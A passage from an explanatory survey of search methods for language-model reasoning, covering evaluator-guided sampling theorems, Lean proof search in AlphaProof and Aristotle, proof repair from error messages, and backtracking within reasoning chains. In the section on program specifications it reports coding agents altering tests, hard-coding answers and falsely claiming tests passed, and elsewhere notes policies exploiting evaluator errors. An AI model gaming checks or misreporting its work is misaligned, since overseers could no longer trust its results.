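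The exact rewards are also essential. Without them, the walk samples finished answers in proportion to the evaluator's scores, even where those scores are wrong. On the earlier hard problem, where only about 5 percent of accepted solutions were right, VGB might find accepted solutions much faster than repeated sampling, but the share that were right would stay the same.

### What ordinary training does not control

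A second theorem drops the assumption of exact rewards and limits only the average errors. At each depth, V̂/V and V/V̂ must each average at most 1 + ε over the beginnings of answers drawn from the target distribution. The number of moves rises to about H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶ / δ⁴.

The guarantee is also weaker. Apart from a share δ of the target distribution, every answer keeps at least a fraction

δ / (48 · H · (1 + ε)²)

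of its target probability. For ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that fraction is 1/19,200. Good answers therefore do not disappear from the output, but they can become rare. If an exact checker is available, the program can draw many answers and keep a correct one, and the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to H.

Rohatgi and colleagues also looked at other limits on the evaluator's error that might seem just as reasonable.

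| Limit on the error | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| Fixed factor at every state, with exact final rewards | Yes, for the right proportions |
| Average factor over beginnings of good answers | Yes, for the weaker guarantee |
| Average factor over states the policy usually reaches | No |
| Fixed difference between score and value | No |
| Mean squared error of the logarithm of the value | No |
| Difference that is small relative to the policy's success rate on the whole problem | Yes, for the weaker guarantee, if that rate is known |

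Keeping the evaluator's scores within a fixed difference of the true values is not enough, even when the final rewards are exact. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and the evaluator scores every state 0 for the first 20 digits and is exact after that. The true values in the first half are below one in a million, so the absolute errors are tiny. Yet the program gets no guidance until it has guessed 21 digits correctly, and the chance of that is about one in two million.

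A low average error over the states the policy usually reaches is not enough, because good answers may lie elsewhere. If the policy rarely takes the first step that a good answer needs, the evaluator can be wrong about everything after that step and still have a low average error. This proof and the one for the squared error of the logarithm apply to programs without exact final rewards. Rohatgi and colleagues expect that, under the squared-logarithm condition, the search would still be very slow with exact rewards, but they have not proved it.

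Ordinary training has both weaknesses. It usually minimizes squared error or a similar loss on rollouts from the policy. This limits the difference between the score and the true success rate rather than their ratio, and only on average over the states that the policy usually reaches. If a state's true success rate is 0.0001 and its score is 0.01, the squared error is only about 0.0001, but the score is 100 times too high. Errors of that size increase the main theorem's bound by a factor of 100 million. They are most likely on hard problems, where successful rollouts are rare and most labels are 0.

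The last row of the table suggests a partial remedy. If the policy solves the problem 20 percent of the time and no score is off by more than 0.02, adding 0.02 to every score is enough for the second theorem to apply. This keeps a promising state from getting a score near 0. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open the question of when standard training meets any of the sufficient conditions.

### Small experiments with brackets and test cases

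Rohatgi and colleagues used evaluators trained on rollouts in their experiments. In one, they trained a small language model on strings of 32 square and round brackets in which every bracket has a matching partner. Round brackets were rare in the training data, so the model often made mistakes when completing a string that began with 16 of them. They trained an evaluator on 10,000 such completions and compared VGB with two methods that choose among several candidate blocks without going back. With a similar number of calls to the policy, no setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings.

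In another experiment, a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB and step-by-step sampling both had exact rewards for finished test cases, so the experiment measured how closely their valid outputs matched the target distribution. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step sampling, a difference of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects in the test cases and in the share of distinct outputs (37.4 percent for VGB and 37.0 percent for step-by-step sampling).

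VGB also helped without a trained evaluator. The task was to write English text without the letter e, and the score depended only on whether the text so far contained an e and how many tokens remained. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated VGB's texts as more coherent than those of the usual method, which blocks forbidden tokens at each step.

These results support backtracking, but they don't test the theorem directly. To save time, the program stopped at the first finished answer it reached, which can distort the proportions. VGB also generally used more computation than step-by-step sampling, and none of these tasks required a long chain of reasoning.

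Two papers extend VGB to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that can fill in the parts of a text in any order, again assuming scores within a fixed factor and exact final rewards. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data. In a two-dimensional test problem, the adapted method's accuracy was similar at all tested levels of evaluator error.

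### How many calls the search needs

Scoring unfinished text can greatly reduce the work of a search. Botta and colleagues consider a policy that writes 0s and 1s with equal probability when the only correct answer is a string of D zeros. Checking only finished strings takes D · 2^D calls to the policy on average. A perfect evaluator that rejects each wrong digit immediately reduces this to 2D. For 20 digits, the averages are about 21 million calls and 40 calls. They also construct tasks for which any method without such an evaluator needs at least 2^(D−1) calls.

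An evaluator that is only roughly right saves less computation than an exact one. In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove that if scores are accurate only to within a constant factor, any general method needs at least about n² evaluator calls for a text of n tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. With an exact evaluator, n calls are enough. For 1,000 tokens, that means roughly a million calls instead of a thousand. The improved version of the random walk comes close to this limit, so a better search algorithm cannot save much more without further information.

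Further information can come from knowing that the target distribution belongs to a given list of M candidates. In that case, Golowich and colleagues need only about n · √(log M) calls, again leaving out some factors. Their algorithm rules out candidates as scores come in. They regard this as a simplified model of test-time training, in which a program updates the policy while working on a problem. But the algorithm must go through the whole list, so it isn't practical for long lists.

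Particle methods give similar guarantees without backtracking. They extend many partial answers at once and, after each step, tend to copy those whose scores have risen and drop those whose scores have fallen. They still need about n² calls in total, but about n of these can run in parallel.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyzes such methods by the mismatch between a state's score and the average score of its continuations. For T steps, the work grows only as a power of T if the relative mismatch per step is at most about 1/T. With larger mismatches, the work grows exponentially on some problems, because mismatches can multiply. Over 100 steps, a mismatch of 1 percent per step compounds to at most a factor of 2.7, but 10 percent per step can reach a factor of nearly 14,000. VGB tolerates larger mismatches as long as they cancel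 out enough to keep every score within a fixed factor of its true value.

Accuracy within a constant factor is not enough for every kind of score. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies searches that try to reach a solution in as few steps as possible, guided by estimates of the expected number of steps remaining. If the estimates are exact, the best strategy is to keep sampling next steps from the state with the lowest estimate until one has a lower estimate, then continue from there and never return to earlier states.

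However, if the estimates can be off by even a small percentage, some problems take exponentially many steps for any search guided by them. Suppose the solution is 100 steps away. A good step leaves 99 steps and a bad one leaves 101, so an evaluator with errors of up to 10 percent can give both the same score. The program then has to explore many branches before the estimates become useful. Azarmehr and colleagues show that the program could overcome this by averaging repeated estimates if their errors were independent. But a neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same state the same score every time, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

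They also tested a modified version that can return to any earlier state, choosing at random but favoring states that GPT-4 rated as promising. On the 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used, it solved 81 percent with an average of 15,300 tokens, including prompts, compared with 74 percent and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. A puzzle counted as solved if either of two runs found a solution, which is fair for a puzzle with an exact checker.

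## Search whose results are checked exactly

VGB's main guarantee depends on exact rewards for finished answers. In mathematics, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can supply them. Most recent searches use the proof assistant Lean with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked.

In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every inference in a finished proof. The search can propose any steps, but it succeeds only when the kernel accepts a complete proof. A bad evaluator can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one. This property is called soundness, and it holds as long as the kernel has no bugs and its axioms are consistent. Soundness does not imply completeness, so the search may still fail to find a proof that exists.

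### One proof, from goal to subgoals

In Lean, a state consists of one or more goals (statements still to prove) and the facts available for proving them. A reasoning step is a tactic, a command that replaces a goal with zero or more new goals. *Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025), a paper on a prover of the same name, illustrates this with a simple law of logic: if P is true and at least one of Q and R is true, then either P and Q are both true or P and R are both true. A proof can go like this:

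| Tactic | Known facts | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the condition | P and (Q or R) | (P and Q) or (P and R) |
| Split the "and" | P; Q or R | (P and Q) or (P and R) |
| Split the "or" into two cases | P and Q in case 1; P and R in case 2 | The same goal in each case |
| Case 1: choose the left side and supply P and Q | – | Case 2 |
| Case 2: choose the right side and supply P and R | – | Nothing |

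The policy might propose choosing the left side before splitting into cases. Lean allows this, but the new goal, "P and Q", does not follow, because R might be true instead of Q. If the evaluator scores this state highly, the search will spend time on it without completing a proof from it.

Aristotle's search can also try to prove the negation of a goal, so it can rule out some dead ends exactly. Here, a counterexample with P and R true and Q false is enough to disprove the goal. Once Lean accepts the disproof, the program can drop the branch without relying on the evaluator.

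One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if the search proves every goal the tactic creates. Aristotle therefore explores the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals, because work on the others would be wasted if that goal were unprovable.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modeled on AlphaZero. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more are needed. When a tactic creates several goals, the system counts only the steps in the longest branch. For example, if one tactic leaves goals that need 3 and 10 more steps and another leaves goals that need 6 and 7, both leave 13 steps in total. Counting the tactic itself, however, the longest branch has 11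 steps for the first and 8 for the second. The search therefore favors tactics that divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The PUCT rule needs a score between 0 and 1, so the program converts an estimate of k remaining steps into γ^(k−1), where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step from completion scores 1, and a goal ten steps away scores 0.39.

The training data for these estimates avoids one fault of rollout labels, which can reward an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer, such as canceling the 6s in 16/64. Lean rejects any proof that contains such a step. However, the network is trained only on attempts that end in a proof or a disproof, so it gets no direct training on goals that the search failed to settle.

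AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. A language model translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day). The system then used about 80,000 TPU-days trying to prove or disprove the statements and learning from the results. A wrong translation did little harm at this stage because it was still a valid exercise.

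For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates hundreds of thousands of variations and trains on them before trying again. The table shows the share of problems solved at different budgets. The three sets contain high-school competition problems (miniF2F), past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

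| Average compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variations, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variations, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the two harder sets, every increase in compute solved more problems. Here, larger searches do not cause the decline seen with learned evaluators, because a false proof can never displace a correct one. But going from 2 minutes to 12 hours takes 360 times as much compute and adds only 10 to 12 points.

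Better guidance reduces the amount of search needed. With 300 descents of the tree, the fully trained network solved about 30 percent of the past IMO problems, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search. The same network both proposes and evaluates, so this comparison doesn't show how much each role contributed to the improvement.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Each solution took two to three days of training on variations of the problem. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

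During a search, AlphaProof uses temporary placeholders for goals it has not yet proved. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and checked that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

### Aristotle

Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It also uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but with a much larger model of over 200 billion parameters. The program merges goals that differ only superficially, so it doesn't need embeddings to estimate which states are equivalent. It bases each tactic's prior on how often the tactic appears among the policy's samples, because the probability of the exact text would penalize tactics that the model can write in many ways.

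The evaluator learns from goals that Aristotle has proved and from nearby goals that it has disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. The disproved and unproved goals serve as examples of unpromising states, but some of the unproved ones may have proofs that the search missed, so the evaluator can learn to underrate similar goals.

A language model also writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results that build up to the theorem) and translates them into Lean for the search to prove. If the search fails, the model revises the list of lemmas and tries again. In its informal proof for one IMO problem, the model confused a sequence that decreases at one point with one that decreases throughout. Aristotle fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean and produced a correct proof.

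Tree search was not the only way to reach this level. *Aristotle* notes that ByteDance's Seed-Prover earned a gold-medal score by writing whole formal proofs and revising them until Lean accepted them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level, but their solutions were in ordinary language and were graded by human judges rather than an exact checker.

### What error messages add to the search

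When Lean rejects a proof, it shows where the error is and often which goal remains. Many provers reduce this output to pass or fail. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses all of it to guide a search.

Their system first has a language model write five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the system keeps the steps before each error as a new state. The model then tries to finish the proof from there, with the rejected attempts and Lean's messages in its prompt.

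One problem is to prove that any number greater than 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five attempts assumed that the number was below 64 and tried to show that its cube root was below 4, but an automatic tactic could not prove that step. The search kept the earlier steps and proved the missing one by showing that if the cube root were at least 4, the number would be at least 64.

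Acharya and colleagues tested the system on 244 miniF2F theorems with two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

| Version | Haiku: theorems proved | Luna: theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Five sampled proofs, no search | 175 | 149 |
| One round of search | 204 | 189 |
| Full search without error messages or rejected attempts | 208 | 197 |
| Full search without the tree | 210 | 204 |
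| Full search without the evaluator | 213 | 207 |
| Full search | 212 | 202 |

The error messages and rejected attempts added four theorems with one model and five with the other. Further rounds of search added more, but the tree itself made little difference. The gain over five sampled proofs is partly due to a larger budget, since a full run cost more than twice as much. A step-by-step agent that also saw Lean's errors proved 209 and 193 theorems, at a higher cost. With Haiku, the search's three-theorem lead over this agent could be chance.

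The evaluator in this system is a language model that scores states and assigns small budgets to theorems that look hopeless. Without it, the search cost 41 percent more with Haiku and 26 percent more with Luna, but proved slightly more theorems.

A model can also learn to use error messages during training. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover with 32 billion parameters, to repair failed proofs. Each node of their tree is a complete attempt with Lean's messages inserted at the lines that caused them. The program can repair any earlier attempt or start a new one. The table shows how many of 660 Putnam problems each version solved with 256 attempts per problem.

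| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original prover, independent attempts | 41 |
| Trained on more correct proofs, independent attempts | 44 |
| Trained to repair, attempts chosen at random | 104 |
| Trained to repair, attempts chosen by a learned evaluator | 110 |

Most of the gain came from learning to repair proofs. The evaluator added six solved problems, but with 64 attempts it added none. The position of the messages also mattered. In a separate test, a smaller prover solved 284 of 477 problems when the messages were inserted at the failing lines and 246 when they were all put at the end.

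Lean's error messages help most with local faults. On the hardest miniF2F problems, repairs fixed about 4 percent of errors in which Lean could not infer a missing piece of information, but less than 0.1 percent of those in which an automatic arithmetic tactic had failed to prove a step. Li and colleagues also list much stronger systems. The best, the closed system Aleph, solved 668 Putnam problems, on a version of the set that apparently includes newer problems.

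### When the search finds no proof

A program that tried every possible Lean text in order of length would eventually find any proof that exists, but this would take far too long to be useful. Some statements also have neither a proof nor a disproof from Lean's axioms. A search that stops without finding a proof therefore doesn't show that the statement is false.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes Aristotle's attempts to formalize two research mathematics papers by writing their proofs in Lean. After more than 40 hours on the first, Aristotle had produced 751 lines with two gaps, both in the hardest parts of the argument. After more than 24 hours on the second, it returned 24 lines with the only theorem unproved. The LeanMarathon system completed both formalizations, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines respectively.

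Lean marks a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", so anyone can see which results are unfinished. Lean has checked LeanMarathon's finished theorems, while Aristotle's versions of the same results remained unproved. The check covers the formal statements, and someone still has to confirm that those statements match the papers.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to prove that for any real number x, if x² = 2, then x⁴ = 4, but mistakenly declares x to be a whole number. No whole number has a square of 2, so the condition can never be met. Lean would accept a proof of the statement, but it would also accept a proof that if x² = 2, then x⁴ = 5, because anything follows from an impossible condition.

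A mistake in formalization can also turn a true statement into a false one. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The claim that x − 5 = 0 only when x = 5 is true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, since x = 3 also satisfies the equation.

Such errors are common in automatic translation. Before the 2024 IMO, Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts judge their translation system on 50 representative IMO problems. It translated 60 percent of the problems correctly on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. For the competition, experts translated the problems by hand.

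People also write faulty formal statements. Aristotle found four false exercises in a few chapters of a Lean-based textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample for each. Acharya and colleagues note that several miniF2F statements are false or trivial as formalized. No sound prover can prove the false ones, and a proof of a trivial one is little evidence of a prover's ability.

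Trying to disprove a formal statement can reveal that it is false, but not that it is true for the wrong reason. When a trusted formal version exists, a prover can try to prove the new one equivalent to it, as AlphaProof did for part of its training data. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. Aristotle's training used a judge to predict whether formal proofs were faithful to the informal originals, so that check was not exact.

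### Tests and specifications for programs

Software tests also give exact results, but only for the inputs they cover. If the tests for a sorting function check only that its output is in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it doesn't correct a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, Lean will accept a proof that a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

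*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes how coding agents also sometimes change the tests, hard-code the expected answers, or claim that tests have passed when they have not. Proofs prevent these shortcuts only if the agent cannot change the specification or add false axioms.

The thesis compares ways of writing programs together with Lean proofs for 423 specifications. GPT-5.4, working as a single agent with up to 50 model calls per specification, solved 95 percent of them. A tree search that branched from different points in the agent's work solved more medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where Yao found that uninterrupted work mattered most.

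### Exact filters combined with learned scores

Many scientific problems are hard to state fully in Lean, but a program can still check parts of the reasoning. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each step as a calculation in a fixed format. A program checks the format, arithmetic and physical units, and discards steps that fail. A learned evaluator then scores the remaining steps for a beam search.

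This filter cannot check whether a calculation answers the question. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram car accelerates from 10 to 30 meters per second, and the problem is to find its final kinetic energy. The correct calculation is ½ · 1,000 · 30² = 450,000 joules. If the model uses the initial speed instead, it gets 50,000 joules. The arithmetic and units are correct, so the step passes.

To teach the evaluator to recognize such errors, Zi and colleagues took correct steps and swapped in a different formula or a variable with the same units. A program then recalculated the results so that the altered steps would pass the filter. The training data contained 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones. GPT-5.2 had judged which original steps were correct, so the training data included any mistakes it made.

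Filtering first also saves computation. The search keeps eight paths and samples four next steps from each, for a total of 32. If a quarter of them fail the exact checks, the evaluator scores only 24. The checks also depend on correct starting quantities. A separate language model extracts these from the problem and gets all of them right in 95.2 percent of cases. If it misreads a speed but keeps the right units, every later calculation can pass the filter and still give a wrong answer.

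## Search inside a single chain of thought

The searches described so far depend on a separate program that stores the tree and picks the next state to explore. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. It works without such a program, so any search takes place in the chain of thought, which may contain an attempt, a remark that something is wrong, and a fresh start.

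### What a tree stores and what a text stores

For the Game of 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a text might read: "13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10. 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. That doesn't work. Wait, from 4, 4 and 10, 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24." A tree search could make the same moves in the same order, but it would keep different records.

| | External tree | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
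| Alternatives | Every step the program has sampled and kept | Only those the model wrote down |
| Scores | A number for each state | None, or a remark such as "this looks promising" |
| Going back | A fixed rule determines when and where | The model may or may not write that it is going back |
| Failed attempts | Usually invisible to other branches | Stay in the text and affect what follows |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each step in a chain has a single successor. Suppose the model was almost as likely to open with 10 − 4 = 6. A tree search that sampled both openings would have stored the second one with its score, and best-first search would return to it once everything else scored lower. The chain has no record of the second opening because the model never wrote it. The model may still write it later, but this isn't guaranteed.

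A single text also has the advantage that a later attempt can use what an earlier one found. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a tree's main advantage is that it controls commitment to unfinished reasoning, not just to final answers.

### How reinforcement learning rewards backtracking

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training in detail. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each question, and fixed rules determined the reward r for each, mainly by checking the answer. Each solution then got the score

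(r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, each right solution scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole text, so a solution that starts badly, backtracks and reaches the right answer gets the same score as one that reaches it directly. Nobody has to label steps or write a rule for when to backtrack.

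During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The solutions grew longer and suddenly used the word "wait" more often. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from written examples and scored 79.8 percent. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

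The DeepSeek team contrasted this with GPT-4o, whose accuracy on the AIME rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent with a majority vote over 64 solutions. They argue that independent samples cannot build on one another. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching within one text.

Long chains also get stuck on some problems that other chains from the same model solve. On the AIME, a majority vote raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, and at least one of 64 solutions was correct on 90 percent of the problems.

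This kind of training can also make a model less likely to write unusual solutions. Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps and tracked correct solutions it had written before training. The two most probable solutions to each problem became about 1.6 times as likely, while the two least probable fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. A correct solution that training never samples earns no reward, and it loses probability as others gain it. If its probability falls by 1 percent per step, about 37 percent of the original probability is left after 100 steps.

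On 500 MATH problems, the trained model scored 74.7 percent. Hong and colleagues reached 74.6 percent with the original model by having their evaluator choose among 16 of its solutions. Much of the gain from training may therefore have come from better selection among solutions the model could already write.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models and tree search

The DeepSeek team had also tried process reward models. They gave three reasons for dropping them:

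- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, which the team called inevitable. Retraining the evaluator takes more compute and complicates the process.

They still thought such evaluators were good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guiding a search, but objected that the benefit was small compared with the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

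For Monte Carlo tree search, they had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags. They then searched for answers using a pre-trained evaluator as a guide, trained both the policy and the evaluator on the results, and repeated the process. The evaluator did not keep improving. The space of possible texts was also too large, so they limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap the search in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbors but worse than others farther away.

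The account gives no measurements for either attempt, so it is hard to tell how badly they failed. A similar loop worked for rStar-Math, but that system handled only mathematics and used Python code to filter its steps, which avoided some of the difficulties DeepSeek describes.

### Training a model on written-out searches

Reinforcement learning can reward backtracking only if the model already does it sometimes. Another approach is to train the model on complete searches, including the mistakes. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies.

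One puzzle is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The written-out search lists five possible first steps and 25 second steps before it reaches a different solution. The text records each state, choice and return to an earlier state, but it leaves out the heuristic values, so the model has to develop its own way of judging states.

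Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with 12 simple strategies, and only 57 percent of the searches found a solution. They trained one model with 250 million parameters on these searches and another on 500,000 direct solutions. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.3 percent and the other solved 25.7 percent. However, the comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because a written-out search can try dozens of combinations and a direct solution tries only one. The model trained on searches also did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it learned from, although it had to do its own arithmetic and they did not.

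Further training that rewarded correct solutions added 5 to 6 points. The improved models solved about 36 percent of 10,000 puzzles that the strategies had failed to solve when generating the training data, and about 4 percent of 10,000 that none of the strategies could solve, so the models had learned to do more than copy any one strategy. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), takes failed searches, adds the steps of a known solution where the model missed them, and trains on the result.

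In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training text may not teach models to search within a chain of thought, because textbooks print finished solutions without the failed attempts. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around points in a plane. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard methods that fail on this problem, and published solutions rarely mention those methods. Xiang and colleagues propose training models on written-out searches, generated for example by Monte Carlo tree search or A*, and then applying reinforcement learning. They call the result Meta Chain-of-Thought.

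A model can also learn from another model's chains. The DeepSeek team trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size that the team trained directly with reinforcement learning.

### How systematically reasoning models explore

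Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, define a systematic exploration as one that makes only moves the problem allows, reaches a solution, and visits only states that help to reach a solution or rule out an alternative. By this strict standard, a beam search that discards the correct path also fails.

To show why small omissions matter, they consider a tree of depth d with two choices at each state and m solutions. If q is the probability that the solver does not overlook a branch it needs, their formula for the chance of finding at least one solution is

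1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The table shows the results for q = 0.9.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten solutions, the solver looks almost perfect up to depth 10 and then declines quickly, so a test with only shallow problems would miss the weakness. The formula treats the solutions as independent. If several lie below the same branch, overlooking that branch loses them all, and the chance of success is lower than the formula gives.

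Lu and colleagues then gave reasoning models eight tasks with known procedures, such as counting islands on a grid and factoring numbers. The models had to write their steps in a fixed format so that a program could check them. The models made several kinds of error, and a program that stores the tree would prevent only some of them.

| Error | Would a stored tree prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Exploring the same state again | Yes, if the program recognizes duplicates |
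| Going back to the wrong state | Yes |
| Skipping part of the possibilities | Only if the policy proposes the missing steps |
| Making a mistake in arithmetic | No, this needs a separate check |

In a Game of 24 puzzle with 2, 8, 12 and 13, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it gave the solution, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another went back and forth between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

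Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical, and measured the share each model found. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. As the number of orderings grew, the share fell for all six models, and it fell faster for the smaller ones.

Length limits could explain part of such a decline. Eight different items have 40,320 orderings, too many to write out in the 32,768 tokens allowed to the three smallest models. The task also tests complete enumeration, whereas most problems need only one solution. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how systematically 2026 models explore.

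Some models can change their answer before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. After each pass, one can read the probability it assigns to each answer to a multiple-choice question. In 32 percent of cases, the model first favored one answer and then switched to another, and the paper reports that switching improved accuracy by 34 percent. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This is a form of backtracking, but the model keeps no list of options that it must return to.

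### Guarantees lost without a stored tree

The search theorems depend on rules that nothing enforces in a chain of thought, such as Levin tree search's order for expanding states, the exploration bonus in Monte Carlo tree search and VGB's probabilities for stepping back. A reasoning model also returns to earlier steps, but no known rule governs when it does so or which step it returns to.

A model also cannot establish that a problem has no solution just by writing in its chain that it has tried every case. Someone still has to confirm that it left none out. By contrast, if a program tries all 3,888 sequences of operations in a Game of 24 puzzle and none works, the puzzle is unsolvable.

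Exact checks on the finished result are equally reliable however the model found that result, and they can still identify a correct solution among many sampled chains.

### Programs that add branches to a chain

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the first 2,048 tokens of a solution. A program then finds the point where the model was least confident, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME, this scored 81.8 percent with 14.2 million tokens, while 32 separate solutions per problem scored 80.1 percent with 20.2 million. Across three models and three problem sets, the method used 3 to 30 percent fewer tokens. Accuracy was usually similar, but one model lost almost 5 points on science questions.

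Other programs step in more often. The method in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) pauses the model after each step and compares possible directions by their estimated chance of success and the computation they require. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic solvers to check reasoning. Its default search sets a minimum score of 0.8 for each step and 0.5 for the running average, and has the model rewrite a step at most twice. These additions restore some of the bookkeeping, but they also make the search depend on a score again.

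### Where explicit trees are still in use

Proof search is the clearest case. AlphaProof, Aristotle and VERITAS all use explicit trees, although VERITAS proved about as many theorems without one.

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues also describe tree searches for software and for agents that act in environments such as websites. For agents, the score combines success with cost, and a typical search uses 20 to 50 rollouts. Going back is harder for an agent than for a program that writes proofs, because the agent may have to restore an earlier situation. It can reload a file or a page, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Most of the software and agent systems in the survey date from 2024 and 2025, and the survey doesn't measure how widely commercial products use them.

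A third use of search is producing training data. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward in a search affects only the problem at hand, while a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Training a model on the solutions that a search finds also changes the model. Developers run the computationally intensive search once, and the trained model can then answer without it. Researchers have used this approach in mathematics, medicine, chemistry and models that process images.

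### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published its training method, many of its settings, its failed attempts and the model's weights. Google DeepMind and Harmonic have described the searches in AlphaProof and Aristotle. Xiang and colleagues have less direct evidence about OpenAI's o1. They argue that it searches within a single chain of thought, because its lead over other models generally grows with the difficulty of the problem, and because other models' solutions are only about as long as people's. Both observations fit that explanation, but a service that samples several chains and returns one could produce similar results.

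Lu and colleagues likewise could use o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only through the developers' own services. DeepSeek's reasons for giving up tree search concern its own training in early 2025 and are not evidence of what other developers chose.

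## How people look ahead when they deliberate

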